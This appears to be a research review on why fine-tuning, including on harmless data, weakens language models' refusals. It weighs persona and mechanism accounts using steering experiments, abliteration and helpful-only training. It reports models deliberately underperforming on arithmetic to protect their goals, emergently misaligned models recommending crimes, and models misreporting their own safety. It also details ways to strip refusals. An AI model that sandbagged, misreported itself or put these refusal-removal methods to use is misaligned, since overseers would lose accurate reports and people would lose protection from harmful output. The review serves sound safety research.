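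The loss does not depend entirely on the chat template. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) examines models trained on another model's answers. In all three model families, these models remained less safe than the originals even with a different chat template, although the size of the loss varied.

### A line that names the old assistant

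A small 2026 experiment found a similar effect by accident. The experimenter fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 conversations meant to be helpful and harmless, without noticing that Qwen's chat template had added its default system prompt to every example. That prompt includes a line identifying the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud.

After fine-tuning, 5.0% of the model's answers were misaligned when this line was present and 2.1% when it was absent. The original model gave no misaligned answers in either case. In one misaligned answer, the fine-tuned model encouraged a user to borrow on a credit card to buy more of a falling stock. Two more training runs gave similar results. The effect is small, and three of the 26 test questions account for almost half of it. The effect is also on bad advice rather than refusals, and some of the older messages in the conversations may have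 been harmful.

Still, the line made the answers worse, even though it names the assistant that Qwen's developers trained and so should have improved them by cueing the old character. Either fine-tuning had changed what the name Qwen stands for in the model, or the line worked only as a sign that the conversation resembled the training data. The experimenter suggests trying the name of a different assistant and a meaningless line of the same length. If the meaningless line had the same effect after appearing in every training example, the effect would not depend on identity.

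### What a summoned role would look like

If refusals return under a different prompt, the model can still produce them, which is evidence against forgetting. But this does not show that the training prompt brought out another character, because any habit learned in fine-tuning may be strongest after the text that preceded it in training. A loss that persists under every prompt could still be due to a new character, if that character has become the default. This could have happened in the identity-shifted model that stayed harmful after Leong's team removed its system prompt.

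A cue that changed several traits together, including some the training data never mentioned, would be better evidence. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions whose answers matched Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favorite composer, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. During training, a system prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. The biographical questions also asked for an unusual answer format, which the researchers kept in their tests.

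Most of the trained models gave their name as Hitler nearly every time with the system prompt, and never or almost never without it. The models had clearly learned a role that a prompt could bring out, even if the prompt didn't ask for one. Telling the model to be funny when role-playing brought out the name in up to 90% of answers in some training runs, and in none in others. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often had this effect. A prompt can therefore bring out a real character just by superficially resembling the training prompt, so how a prompt triggers a behavior doesn't show what kind of behavior it is.

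The name a model gave itself also predicted little about the rest of its behavior. With the training prompt, the models almost always called themselves Hitler, but only 13% of their answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 6% without a system prompt. Lyu and colleagues measured only harmful answers and success at the training task, so their experiments can't show whether other traits changed with the prompt.

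## Steering a compliant persona to test whether it controls refusal

A model can take a new name without taking on the traits that go with it, so testing the character account requires a measure that doesn't depend on what the model calls itself. Researchers can use persona directions in the residual stream, either reading them to see which traits a model is expressing or adding them to see whether a trait changes how often the model refuses.

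### Finding the direction of a trait

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the usual method for computing a persona vector in *Persona Vectors* (2025). Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) describe its steps in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. The model answers the same questions under two opposite instructions, such as to be evil and to be harmless. One question is what to do with a neighbor's lost wallet full of cash. Another language model scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the intended trait and for coherence. The researchers discard answers with low scores, average the model's states for each kind of answer, and subtract one average from the other.

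Chen's team found that persona directions can detect when fine-tuning has changed a model's character, and also used them to screen training data. If the answers in a dataset lie further along the evil direction than the model's own answers would, training on them should make the model more evil. The character account therefore predicts that data that weaken refusals also move the model along some persona direction. However, *Objective Matters* (2026) reports only modest shifts in traits such as narcissism after small and medium amounts of training on harmless tasks.

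Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract persona directions from OLMo-3 after only 0.22% of pretraining, and these directions still steered the finished chat model. This fits the theory that post-training selects from characters learned in pretraining, but it does not show that refusals depend on which character is active.

### Distance from the assistant

Lu and colleagues measured how far a model is from its usual character. They had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, with five system prompts per role, and averaged its internal states for each role. They defined the Assistant Axis as the ordinary assistant's average state minus the average over all the roles. The consultant and reviewer roles lie toward the assistant's end of this axis, and the ghost and bard roles lie toward the opposite end.

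Lu's team tested whether distance from the assistant persona predicts harm. They opened conversations with one of 2,750 combinations of a role and an unrelated question, then made one of 440 harmful requests. The further the first answer was from the assistant persona, the more often the second was harmful. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, which when squared means that distance accounts for only 15% to 27% of the variation. Models very rarely gave harmful answers when they were near the assistant persona, but they did not always give them when they were far from it.

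Angels and demons are about equally far from the assistant on the Assistant Axis, but the demon role led to more harmful answers. The axis is a single dimension, so roles at the same position on it can still differ in other ways, such as benevolence. Lu and colleagues needed 4 to 19 dimensions, depending on the model, to capture 70% of the differences between roles. Leaving the assistant character therefore need not weaken refusals, and fine-tuning on Queen Catherine's lines barely weakened them.

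The axis also affects behavior. Lu and colleagues tested prompts that assign a role likely to go along with harmful requests, and models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time. They then set a minimum for each state's projection onto the axis. If the minimum is 2 and a state's projection is −1, they add three units of the assistant direction. If the projection is already above 2, they change nothing. In two models, this reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without reducing general ability. In a separate test that pushed all states toward the assistant, the models mostly redirected the conversation to something harmless instead of refusing, so the assistant's good behavior evidently includes more than refusals.

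Ordinary requests can return a model to its assistant persona. Lu's team had Qwen3-32B play a broker of illegal insider information, and it consistently answered unethical questions. After several ordinary requests for explanations, its internal state returned to the assistant's range, and it refused the next harmful question in half of the repeated runs. This counts somewhat against explaining the effects of benign fine-tuning as a change of character, because the Alpaca dataset consists largely of such requests. However, changing a model's weights may not have the same effect as continuing a conversation.

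### Adding a compliant direction

Zhong and Li tested the gating account by steering Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B toward compliance. They wrote eight system prompts that asked for complete, direct answers and eight that asked for evasion and refusal. For each set, they averaged the models' states at the last token before the answer, then subtracted the refusal average from the compliance average to get a compliant direction. They added this direction at layer 20 while the models responded to 313 harmful requests.

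The table shows the results in percent. An answer counts as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I can't". Any other answer counts as harmful if either of two automatic judges, Llama Guard or StrongREJECT, rated it harmful. Every row after the first includes the compliant direction.

| Intervention | Llama: refusals | Llama: harmful | Llama: neither | Qwen: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
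| None | 97.4 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 69.0 |
| Compliant direction added | 1.6 | 42.2 | 56.2 | 31.9 |
| Refusal added at layer 14 | 2.6 | 95.8 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| Refusal added at layer 22 | 42.8 | 30.7 | 26.5 | 69.6 |
| Refusal added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5 | 24.6 | 9.9 | 70.0 |
| Compliant direction removed at layer 18 | 1.9 | 46.0 | 52.1 | 28.1 |
| Compliant direction removed at layer 20 | 96.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 67.1 |
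| Compliant direction removed at layer 22 | 85.9 | 10.2 | 3.8 | 75.7 |
| Compliant direction removed at layer 24 | 49.8 | 18.8 | 31.3 | 38.3 |
| Random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6 | 44.4 | 54.0 | 32.3 |

Steering with the compliant direction almost eliminated refusals in Llama and more than halved them in Qwen. Adding the refusal direction after layer 20 restored refusals at least partly, but adding it earlier did not. Zhong and Li conclude that the models still compute a refusal and that the persona blocks its expression late in the network.

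### Undoing the injection

The most striking recovery in Llama, to 96.8%, came from removing the compliant direction at layer 20, exactly where Zhong and Li had added it. If v is the compliant direction with length 1 and c is the amount added to a state h, removing v gives

(h + cv) − [(h + cv) · v]v = h − (h · v)v.

The added amount c cancels out, so the result is the same as if they had added nothing and only removed the small compliant component that was already there. The recovery at this layer therefore mainly shows that Llama refuses harmful requests without steering. Removal at layer 18 could not have worked because the injection came two layers later.

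The results at layers 22 and 24 are more informative because other layers could have used the injected direction by then. Removing it turned 85.9% of answers back into refusals at layer 22 but only 49.8% at layer 24. Qwen's refusals recovered fully at layer 22 and hardly at all at layer 24. Removing a random direction at layer 22 had no effect in either model, so the recovery was specific to the compliant direction. By layer 24, the injection had caused changes that removing the direction could not fully reverse.

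This does not show that there is a gate in the late layers, because a direction injected at layer 20 can only affect the layers after it. A compliant character created by a prompt or fine-tuning could act much earlier. If Zhong and Li had injected the direction at layer 10 and removal had stopped working by layer 14, the gate's apparent location would have depended on the injection layer.

### Adding refusals back

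The failure of the early refusal direction is also weak evidence for a late gate. With refusal added at layer 14, Llama Guard rated 98.1% of Llama's answers unsafe, but the average StrongREJECT score was 0.008 out of 1. A third judge, which scored how much usable harmful information an answer contained, averaged 0.01 out of 3. Llama Guard's input also includes the request, so it may have rated useless answers unsafe because the requests were harmful.

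Adding refusal early, at layer 14, seems to have disrupted Llama by itself. Removing the compliant direction at layer 22 restored refusals to 85.9% without the early addition, but only to 31.9% with it. Zhong and Li acknowledge that early addition may cause a separate failure, and they rest their main claim on removing the persona. They had first checked that adding refusal at this layer could by itself make a model refuse harmless requests. But they report no test of early addition alone on the 313 harmful requests, so it is unclear how much damage it does there.

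The late additions are better evidence for gating. Adding a refusal direction can make a model refuse anything, but here it caused no refusals on 50 harmless questions. It must have combined with something that survived the steering and is specific to harmful requests. This could be a blocked refusal signal, as Zhong and Li propose, or the recognition of harm, which would also survive under the character and mechanism accounts.

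Even these recoveries are somewhat uncertain. With refusal added at layers 22 and 24, 65.5% of Llama's answers contained a refusal phrase, yet Llama Guard rated 53.7% of all answers unsafe. At least 19% of answers therefore contained a refusal phrase and were still rated unsafe, so some of the restored refusals may have been only an opening phrase.

### Refusing less without helping more

More than half of the steered Llama's answers were neither refusals nor harmful. Zhong and Li call all such answers degenerate and describe them as typically incoherent or off-topic. The label also applies to 25.9% of the unsteered Qwen's answers, and some of the answers it covers were probably sensible ones that avoided harm without using a stock refusal phrase. The steered models answered all 50 harmless questions coherently, so steering along the compliant direction had not damaged their writing in general.

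The judges disagree about the remaining answers too. Llama Guard rated 41.9% of the steered Llama's answers unsafe, while the average StrongREJECT score was 0.07. The 150-token limit may have cut some answers off before they became harmful. The results clearly show a loss of refusals, but not how often the model gave real help.

Adding a random direction could also have caused some harmful answers, but Zhong and Li only tested removing one. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) added random directions to the same two models in *The Rogue Scalpel*. Average harmful compliance rose only to 4.6% in Llama and 3.8% in Qwen, so random disruption is unlikely to explain most of the effect.

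### A persona or a habit of answering?

The compliant direction may not represent a persona. The prompts used to compute it mention no new name, history or moral outlook. Half of them told the model to evade or refuse questions, and subtracting the model's average state on those prompts yields a direction that points away from refusing, so it is unsurprising that adding it suppresses refusals.

Zhong and Li checked that persona directions can change a model's manner, and found that directions for opposite traits, such as hostile and patient, had nearly opposite effects on the hostility and warmth of its answers. They don't report this check for the compliant direction, so there is no evidence that it changed anything except whether the model answered.

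The compliant direction also relates to the Assistant Axis differently than a new character would. Its cosine with the axis was 0.10 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, so it points slightly toward the assistant. The refusal direction's cosine with the axis was −0.12 in Llama and −0.06 in Qwen, but this is weak evidence about whether refusals depend on the assistant character. Researchers compute the refusal direction by comparing harmful and harmless requests, and the assistant responds to both, so whatever the character contributes to both sets of states cancels out.

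A general tendency to answer could weaken refusals just as a compliant character could. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that steering with compliance directions learned from harmless data weakens refusals by making the model less likely to open with one and by making its internal states for harmful requests more like those for harmless requests. This result closely resembles what Cao's team found after benign fine-tuning, and the mechanism account can explain the result without any change in the model's character.

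Adding the persona direction could still cancel the refusal signal directly, even though its cosine with the refusal direction is low (−0.18 in Llama). The reduction depends on the length of the added vector as well as the cosine. If an activation has a refusal component of 3, adding a vector of length 20 with a cosine of −0.18 lowers that component by 20 × 0.18 = 3.6, which is enough to cancel it.

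Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) studied this overlap for several traits, including openness and self-awareness, in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. In a test where the prompt dictated how the answer had to begin, a direction's cosine with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in its effect on harmful answers in five of six models. But removing the overlapping part from the directions before adding them reduced their effects by only 11% to 25% on average. So direct cancellation probably explains a small part of the compliant direction's effect. Zhong and Li could have checked this by removing the overlap from their own direction.

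### Other tests of the gate

A prompt can create a much fuller persona than an injected direction can. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict which of two tasks Gemma-3-27B would choose. With the usual assistant persona, the probe's scores were 4.52 points higher for harmless tasks than for harmful ones. When a prompt gave the model an evil persona, the scores were 1.15 points higher for harmful tasks. Adding the probe's direction made the evil persona more evil but did not measurably make the assistant more evil. The active persona can therefore change what an internal signal does, which is the basic idea of the gating account, though the signal here concerns preferences, not refusals.

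The gating account also predicts that removing a persona will restore refusals, but the evidence for this is less favorable. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) tests this in Falcon-Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer. When the researchers removed the direction for the role, role-play prompts still obtained harmful answers 79.5% of the time. Strengthening the refusal direction instead reduced this to 38.0%, and doing both reduced it to 17.5%. The role seems to have weakened the refusal signal as well as blocking it, or removing one direction may have left much of the role in place. It is uncertain whether this also applies to Llama and Qwen, which are transformers.

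Models that reason before they answer may have another chance to refuse. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, could not extract an evil direction from gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to play an evil character. They instead took the direction from a version fine-tuned to put finishing a task above honesty and consent. Adding this direction to the original model at every token raised the average evil score to 61.6 out of 100. Some refusals remained, and they appeared midway through the model's reasoning, when it detected where that reasoning was heading. Zeng and colleagues ran no control with random directions, so they could not separate the effect of the evil direction from that of a general disturbance.

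### From steering to fine-tuning

Zhong and Li did not test a fine-tuned model, so applying their result to identity-shifting is an inference. The inference is reasonable because the signal that separates harmful from harmless requests was still present in the identity-shifted model that Leong's team examined. But that model had learned a phrase of agreement, which could have overridden a refusal without any persona.

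Removing the compliant direction from an identity-shifted model would directly test whether that direction controls refusal. Nobody has added a steering direction to such a model, so if refusals returned, the compliant direction would have to be part of what fine-tuning changed. Removal is a stronger test than addition because adding a direction can change a behavior even when the direction isn't its normal cause. For example, in *PRISM* (2026), adding a direction meant to represent faked good behavior raised Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance from 41.6% to 71.8%, but removing the direction did not have the effect expected if the model relied on it.

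The closest existing experiment on fine-tuned models is in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* by Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026). They trained three chat models on data that showed either sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) or hallucination (making things up). In some runs they used preventative steering, which adds the direction for the trait during training and removes it afterwards. This is meant to supply the trait from outside so that training builds less of it into the weights. The table shows the percentage of HarmBench attacks that succeeded.

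| Model | Sycophancy data | Hallucination data | Hallucination data, direction added in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 61.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 72.3 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 91.2 | 6.3 |

In all three models, fine-tuning on hallucination data weakened refusals far more than fine-tuning on sycophancy data. One would expect the opposite if fine-tuning weakened refusals by making the assistant more eager to please. Adding the sycophancy direction during training had only small effects, and in Llama it slightly raised the rate of harmful answers, to 11.9%.

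The hallucination direction protected refusals well on this test, but most of the improvement came at strengths where the trained models still scored above 96% for hallucination, so the protection did not come from preventing that trait. A model that learns to make things up may also learn to answer when it should decline. If the direction supplies that tendency during training, the model may learn less of it, which could protect refusals while leaving the other habits of hallucination in place. The benefit was smaller on XSTest, another set of unsafe requests, where the two Qwen models still complied with roughly 25% to 43%. Tang and colleagues ran each condition only once and did not test a random direction for comparison, so a general disturbance of training could also explain some of the protection.

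## What models without refusals say about themselves

Steering experiments try to change a model's character and then count its refusals. The converse test starts with a model that has lost its refusals and looks for changes in its character. A model that has lost only a narrow refusal mechanism might even criticize its own harmful answers, whereas one whose character has changed should not object to them.

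Helpful-only models, which developers deliberately train to comply with every request, make this test possible. Researchers need such models because one that refuses questions about biological weapons, for example, will not reveal how much it knows. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a 2026 study from the research training programs MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, examines several, including versions of Anthropic's Claude models Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and Jinx, a version of Qwen3-32B. For comparison, the study also includes a Qwen3.5 model that lost its refusals without training, when the refusal direction was removed from its weights.

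### Regret after complying

The researchers gave the models harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a set of test requests and a scoring method, and then questioned them about their answers. Jinx and the helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often expressed regret and called those answers inappropriate.

The developers had not published how they trained these models, so the team also trained its own, starting from Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. The team trained them on examples of compliance with harmful requests, then used reinforcement learning to reward compliance, with math problems mixed in to preserve general ability. These anti-refusal models also expressed regret very often. When asked about refusals, the Haiku version described them as part of its own values.

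The mechanism account predicts this. A commenter on the study took the regret as a sign that refusal is "mostly a surface-level learned response". One of the researchers replied that the new compliance seemed to be the shallow part, since the models returned to their old stated values when pressed. The two agreed that refusal may be shallow and a model's sense of ethics deeper.

Regret could also be a form of sycophancy. A user who asks how a model feels about a harmful answer may seem to disapprove of it, and most of these models readily agreed with users, even those who expressed delusions. But some models that the team trained differently also went along with delusions yet rarely expressed regret, so sycophancy is probably not the whole explanation.

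The team also looked for internal signs of guilt in its versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B. They built emotion probes from stories and applied them while the models answered pairs of questions, such as one about which houseplants are toxic and the same question from someone who wants to poison a roommate. The probes for guilt and desperation responded more strongly to the harmful version, but generally less than the probe for calm. The models therefore don't seem to have strong hidden guilt while they comply, and the regret may form only when someone asks.

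### An instruction to refuse

A second test relies less on what a model says about itself. The researchers added a system prompt telling the models to be helpful, honest and harmless and to refuse harmful requests. An agent whose character is to follow instructions should follow this one too. Most of the existing helpful-only models still complied with harmful requests, although they could follow other system prompts.

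This is hard to explain as obedience. It is easier to explain if the models can no longer readily refuse, even when told to. Another possibility is that training rewarded them for answering harmful requests so consistently that the habit outweighs the system prompt. Either change would be narrower than taking on a new, obedient character.

### Training a helpful-only character

The researchers then tried to give the models a character that matched their behavior. They wrote a constitution, a document that describes a helpful-only assistant, and added conversations in which the model is asked about it. In another version, they also trained the models on synthetic documents based on the constitution. The table compares this fullest version with anti-refusal training alone.

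| Test | Anti-refusal training only | With the constitution and documents |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Mostly complies | Mostly complies |
| Questions about its harmful answers | Very often expresses regret | Very rarely does |
| "Do you try to refuse harmful requests?" | Describes refusing as one of its values | Sometimes says yes, but cites developers' instructions |
| System prompt asking for refusals | Often complies anyway | Complies less often |
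| Broader misalignment | Some, generally growing during training | Less |
| Users with delusions | Often agrees with them | Still often agrees |

This is the clearest contrast so far between a broken refusal mechanism and a changed character. The two versions started from the same models and complied with harmful requests at similarly high rates, so a standard safety test would hardly distinguish them. But one version's responses still read like those of an assistant that should have refused, while the other's mostly read like those of an assistant with no objection.

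The Haiku version trained on the conversations but not the documents often cited its constitution in its reasoning and wrote that there was "no reason to refuse". The version trained on both almost never did this and just worked on the task, as one would expect if the character had become its default.

The training conversations covered the constitution directly, so the models learned much of what they later said about themselves, just as identity-shifted models learn their new names. The researchers also had to specify that the models should obey a system prompt asking for refusals, because this did not follow automatically from a helpful-only character.

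Unintended effects are better evidence of a broader change. The models trained on the documents more often did badly on arithmetic on purpose when given information suggesting that a high score would interfere with their goals, and they explained in their reasoning that completing the task would hinder those goals. The documents therefore seem to have changed more than the models' answers to questions about refusing, though not in a way the researchers wanted.

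### Where the contrast is less tidy

The models kept some of their original character even after the fullest training. When asked whether it had been trained to be helpful, honest and harmless or only helpful, the Haiku version often chose the former. This answer may not be a failure of self-knowledge, because the original Haiku 4.5 was trained that way. The helpful-only versions of Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also still refused harmful requests, Sonnet quite often and Opus to some extent.

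Anti-refusal training also changed behavior other than refusals. Some models showed emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Jinx recommended crimes and said it wished for world domination. The helpful-only Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less often, usually by saying it wished for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. Many helpful-only models also ignored a user's bereavement or breakup when answering an unrelated question, while ordinary assistants almost always expressed sympathy.

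A model that expresses regret for helping with a crime but recommends crimes to other users is neither the old assistant nor a consistent new character. The character account can explain part of this, because the training answers suggest an assistant without scruples. In informal experiments by the commenter, training on harmful answers in a neutral style caused much less misalignment than training on openly obedient or enthusiastic ones, which supports this explanation. If this holds more generally, the vow of obedience in the identity-shifting data could matter as well as the loss of refusals.

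Training a model without refusals does not by itself make it broadly misaligned. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o trained on data with refusals removed and rewarded for answering every query. It scored 7% on a misalignment test because of a few narrow problems, such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but showed no general misalignment. After further training on incorrect answers, it became about as misaligned as safety-trained versions given the same further training.

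Experiments with base models also complicate the mechanism account. When the helpful-only team trained base models only on harmless math conversations, the models learned to follow instructions on other topics too, but some often refused harmful requests, even though nobody had trained them to refuse. These models may have learned from pretraining text that assistants refuse such requests, and taken on that character when they began to answer questions. If so, refusals come with the assistant character, at least at first.

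### Removing refusals without any training examples

The Qwen3.5 model without a refusal direction is a useful comparison because it was not trained on examples of compliance that might suggest a different character. Even so, it was somewhat misaligned on several tests, supported users' delusions and kept complying when instructed to refuse in a system prompt. The commenter, however, had found that removing the direction was "quite surgical" and preserved the original model's tendencies, although some refusals remained. This was a week of informal work, and different models or tests could explain the disagreement.

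One result does show a model's political viewpoint surviving the loss of its refusals. Qwen's developers trained their models to avoid topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. When allowed to reason, the original Qwen3.5 took the party's side on 72.5% of questions about such topics and refused to answer another 21%. Without the refusal direction, the model never refused, and it took the party's side 96.5% of the time. This fits the mechanism account, although the model may have learned some of the viewpoint in pretraining.

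Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested whether removing a model's refusal direction affects only refusals, using a task that gives models no reason to refuse. Two models, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, predicted whether each of 60 Polish stocks would rise or fall over 18 weeks. Given the same evidence, Gemma predicted a rise 12.2 percentage points more often without the refusal direction, and Qwen 7.4 points more often. The modified Gemma reported slightly lower confidence, and the modified Qwen reported higher confidence.

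Removing the direction thus changes more than refusals, but these changes do not give the model a recognizable new character. The optimism may be related to Arditi's team's finding that models without the direction were less likely to contradict a false premise. Fafuła compared the modified models only with the originals, so removing some other direction might have had similar effects.

### Harmless data as a control

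The helpful-only study also replaced the examples of compliance with the same amount of harmless data. The models still rarely complied with harmful requests and showed no egregious misalignment. The other effects therefore came from the examples of compliance, not from fine-tuning itself.

Differences in training data, model and training method may explain why this result differs from those of studies that found large losses after benign fine-tuning, including the one that used only 100 harmless examples. The training mix in the helpful-only study also contained math problems, and narrow exercises of this kind seldom weaken refusals. The choice of model matters too, and Cao's team found only moderate losses in Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of the same models. The training method can matter even more, since 100 Alpaca examples did not weaken Llama's refusals when it was trained with LoRA.

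Reasoning may also have protected the models. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice and varied how much of it was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, it behaved like a model trained only on correct advice until more than three-quarters of the data were harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model's behavior and readings of its internal states worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. Even meaningless text in place of reasoning seemed to hide some of the change.

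The main results of the helpful-only study come from models that reasoned before answering, and its fine-tuned models showed more misalignment when they did not reason. The controls' low rate of compliance with harmful requests may therefore not carry over to models that answer immediately, as most models in the earlier benign fine-tuning experiments did.

### Personality tests after benign fine-tuning

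A test for egregious misalignment could easily miss a slight shift toward a more compliant character. *Objective Matters* looked for smaller changes with questionnaires on the Dark Triad traits of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. The researchers trained models with LoRA on GSM8K and other specialized tasks, using 25,000 to 800,000 tokens, and then measured how much probability a model gave to the answers a person with each trait would choose.

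After ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B's dark-trait scores rose clearly only at 400,000 tokens or more. Refusals can disappear much sooner. Five passes over 100 Alpaca examples removed most of Llama's refusals. Those 500 examples would have to average 800 tokens each to reach 400,000, and Alpaca's examples are much shorter. If dark traits develop as slowly with Alpaca as with GSM8K, they can't explain the loss of refusals. It's uncertain whether they do, because Alpaca is a different kind of data and the Alpaca runs changed all the weights.

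The fine-tuned models in *Objective Matters* also kept most of their refusals. The paper tested them with five kinds of prompts meant to get around refusals, such as asking the model to play an unrestricted assistant. Averaged over all amounts of training, these prompts succeeded 8.5% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K and at most 12.4% after any of the four tasks. One likely reason is the gentle training settings, which included a step size a tenth of the one that Costa and Vicente used to train their Qwen models on code.

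Personality and refusals did not always change together across training methods. One method, inoculation prompting, adds explicit requests for bad behavior to half of the training prompts, so that the model associates such behavior with being asked for it. At 800,000 tokens of GSM8K, this kept the attack success rate at 9.3%, yet dark traits increased about as much as with ordinary fine-tuning. Another method penalizes the model for departing from its original predictions,

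total error = task error + λ × divergence from the original model,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. It prevented almost any change in the dark traits, but its average attack success rate on GSM8K was 11.5%, higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers nevertheless describe ordinary fine-tuning as more vulnerable, because its attack success rate grew faster at the largest amounts of training.

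This is modest evidence that refusals and personality can change separately. But an assistant can become more compliant without becoming narcissistic or cruel, so the questionnaires could miss the change that matters most to the character account. Questions about deference to users or willingness to break rules for them would be a better test.

Costa and Vicente measured alignment more generally, with eight open-ended questions and a judge that scored the answers from 0 to 100. The table shows how training on secure code, which had made role-play less consistent, affected the models' ordinary answers.

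| Model | Alignment: original | After secure code | After insecure code | Coherence: original | After secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 | 99.2 | 95.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 | 99.5 | 98.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 | 98.8 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 | 96.7 | 76.7 |

Fine-tuning on harmless code left both GPT models as well aligned as before. The two Qwen models scored lower on alignment, but their coherence fell much further, so the judge may have marked them down more for confused answers than for bad values. A gentler fine-tune on good medical advice still reduced the consistency of role-play by 26% in two Qwen models.

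Most of this inconsistency was minor. After training on secure code, when a model playing the same character rated a question differently, the ratings usually differed by only one point. On a personality questionnaire, GPT-4o became 57% less consistent, but the average differences between its characters hardly changed. Benign fine-tuning thus made the models play characters less consistently without clearly moving the assistant toward another character. Costa and Vicente did not test harmful requests, so it is unknown whether the less consistent models also refused less.

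Kaplan measured both traits and refusals in the same models. Harmful medical advice made them more self-interested and more willing to fulfill harmful requests, while correct advice had a far smaller effect. In a preliminary test of seven traits, two clearly shifted but the overall score did not change. A stable average on a personality test is therefore weak evidence that a model's character is unchanged.

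### Whether self-descriptions can be trusted

Expressions of regret and questionnaire answers are both self-reports. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that models' self-ratings clearly tracked their behavior. Misaligned models rated themselves as more harmful than the original models did, then as less harmful after the researchers realigned them.

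Later experiments produced large exceptions. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on six kinds of harmful data and asked each version whether a description of an aligned or a misaligned AI system fit it better. Versions trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned description at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always chose the aligned one. Yet over ten attempts at each test question, the version trained on bad security advice gave at least one harmful answer to 97% of the questions, and the one trained on bad legal advice did so for 92%.

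The insecure-code version also disowned its most harmful answers. Shown one of its own answers next to an invented alternative, it picked its own 97% of the time when the answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time when it was very harmful. This resembles the regret of the helpful-only models, but this model behaved badly on a wide range of topics. Regret therefore does not prove that the old character is intact, since a model may keep the assistant's way of describing itself long after its behavior has changed. Failure to refuse when told to refuse is stronger evidence of a broken mechanism, because it doesn't depend on how the model describes itself.

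Models are even worse at reporting accidental changes in their own safety. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B from a public website. They compared each version's answers to 1,523 harmful requests with those of its original model, and asked the fine-tuned version whether it had become safer, riskier or neither in a category such as fraud. They also trained adapters, small additions to the network, to help models answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for models and categories left out of the adapters' training.

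| Method | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Always giving the most common answer | 48.4 | 51.0 |
| Asking the model directly | 22.3 | 31.8 |
| Best trained adapter | 56.3 | 51.9 |

The untrained models did worse than chance, probably because they gave nearly the same answer whatever had changed. Suppose a model always gives one of three answers and is right with probability p. Its F1 score is 2p / (1 + p) for that answer and zero for the other two, so the average is

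F1 = 2p / [3(1 + p)].

For p = 0.223, this is 12.2%, close to the 12.9% that Yoshida and colleagues measured for Qwen.

Asking a model how fine-tuning changed it is harder than asking whether it values refusals, because it must compare itself with an earlier version. The adapters show that the models contain some information about the change, but for Gemma the best adapter barely beat always giving the most common answer. A fine-tuned model's claim that it is as safe as before is therefore weak evidence, even if nobody trained it to say so.
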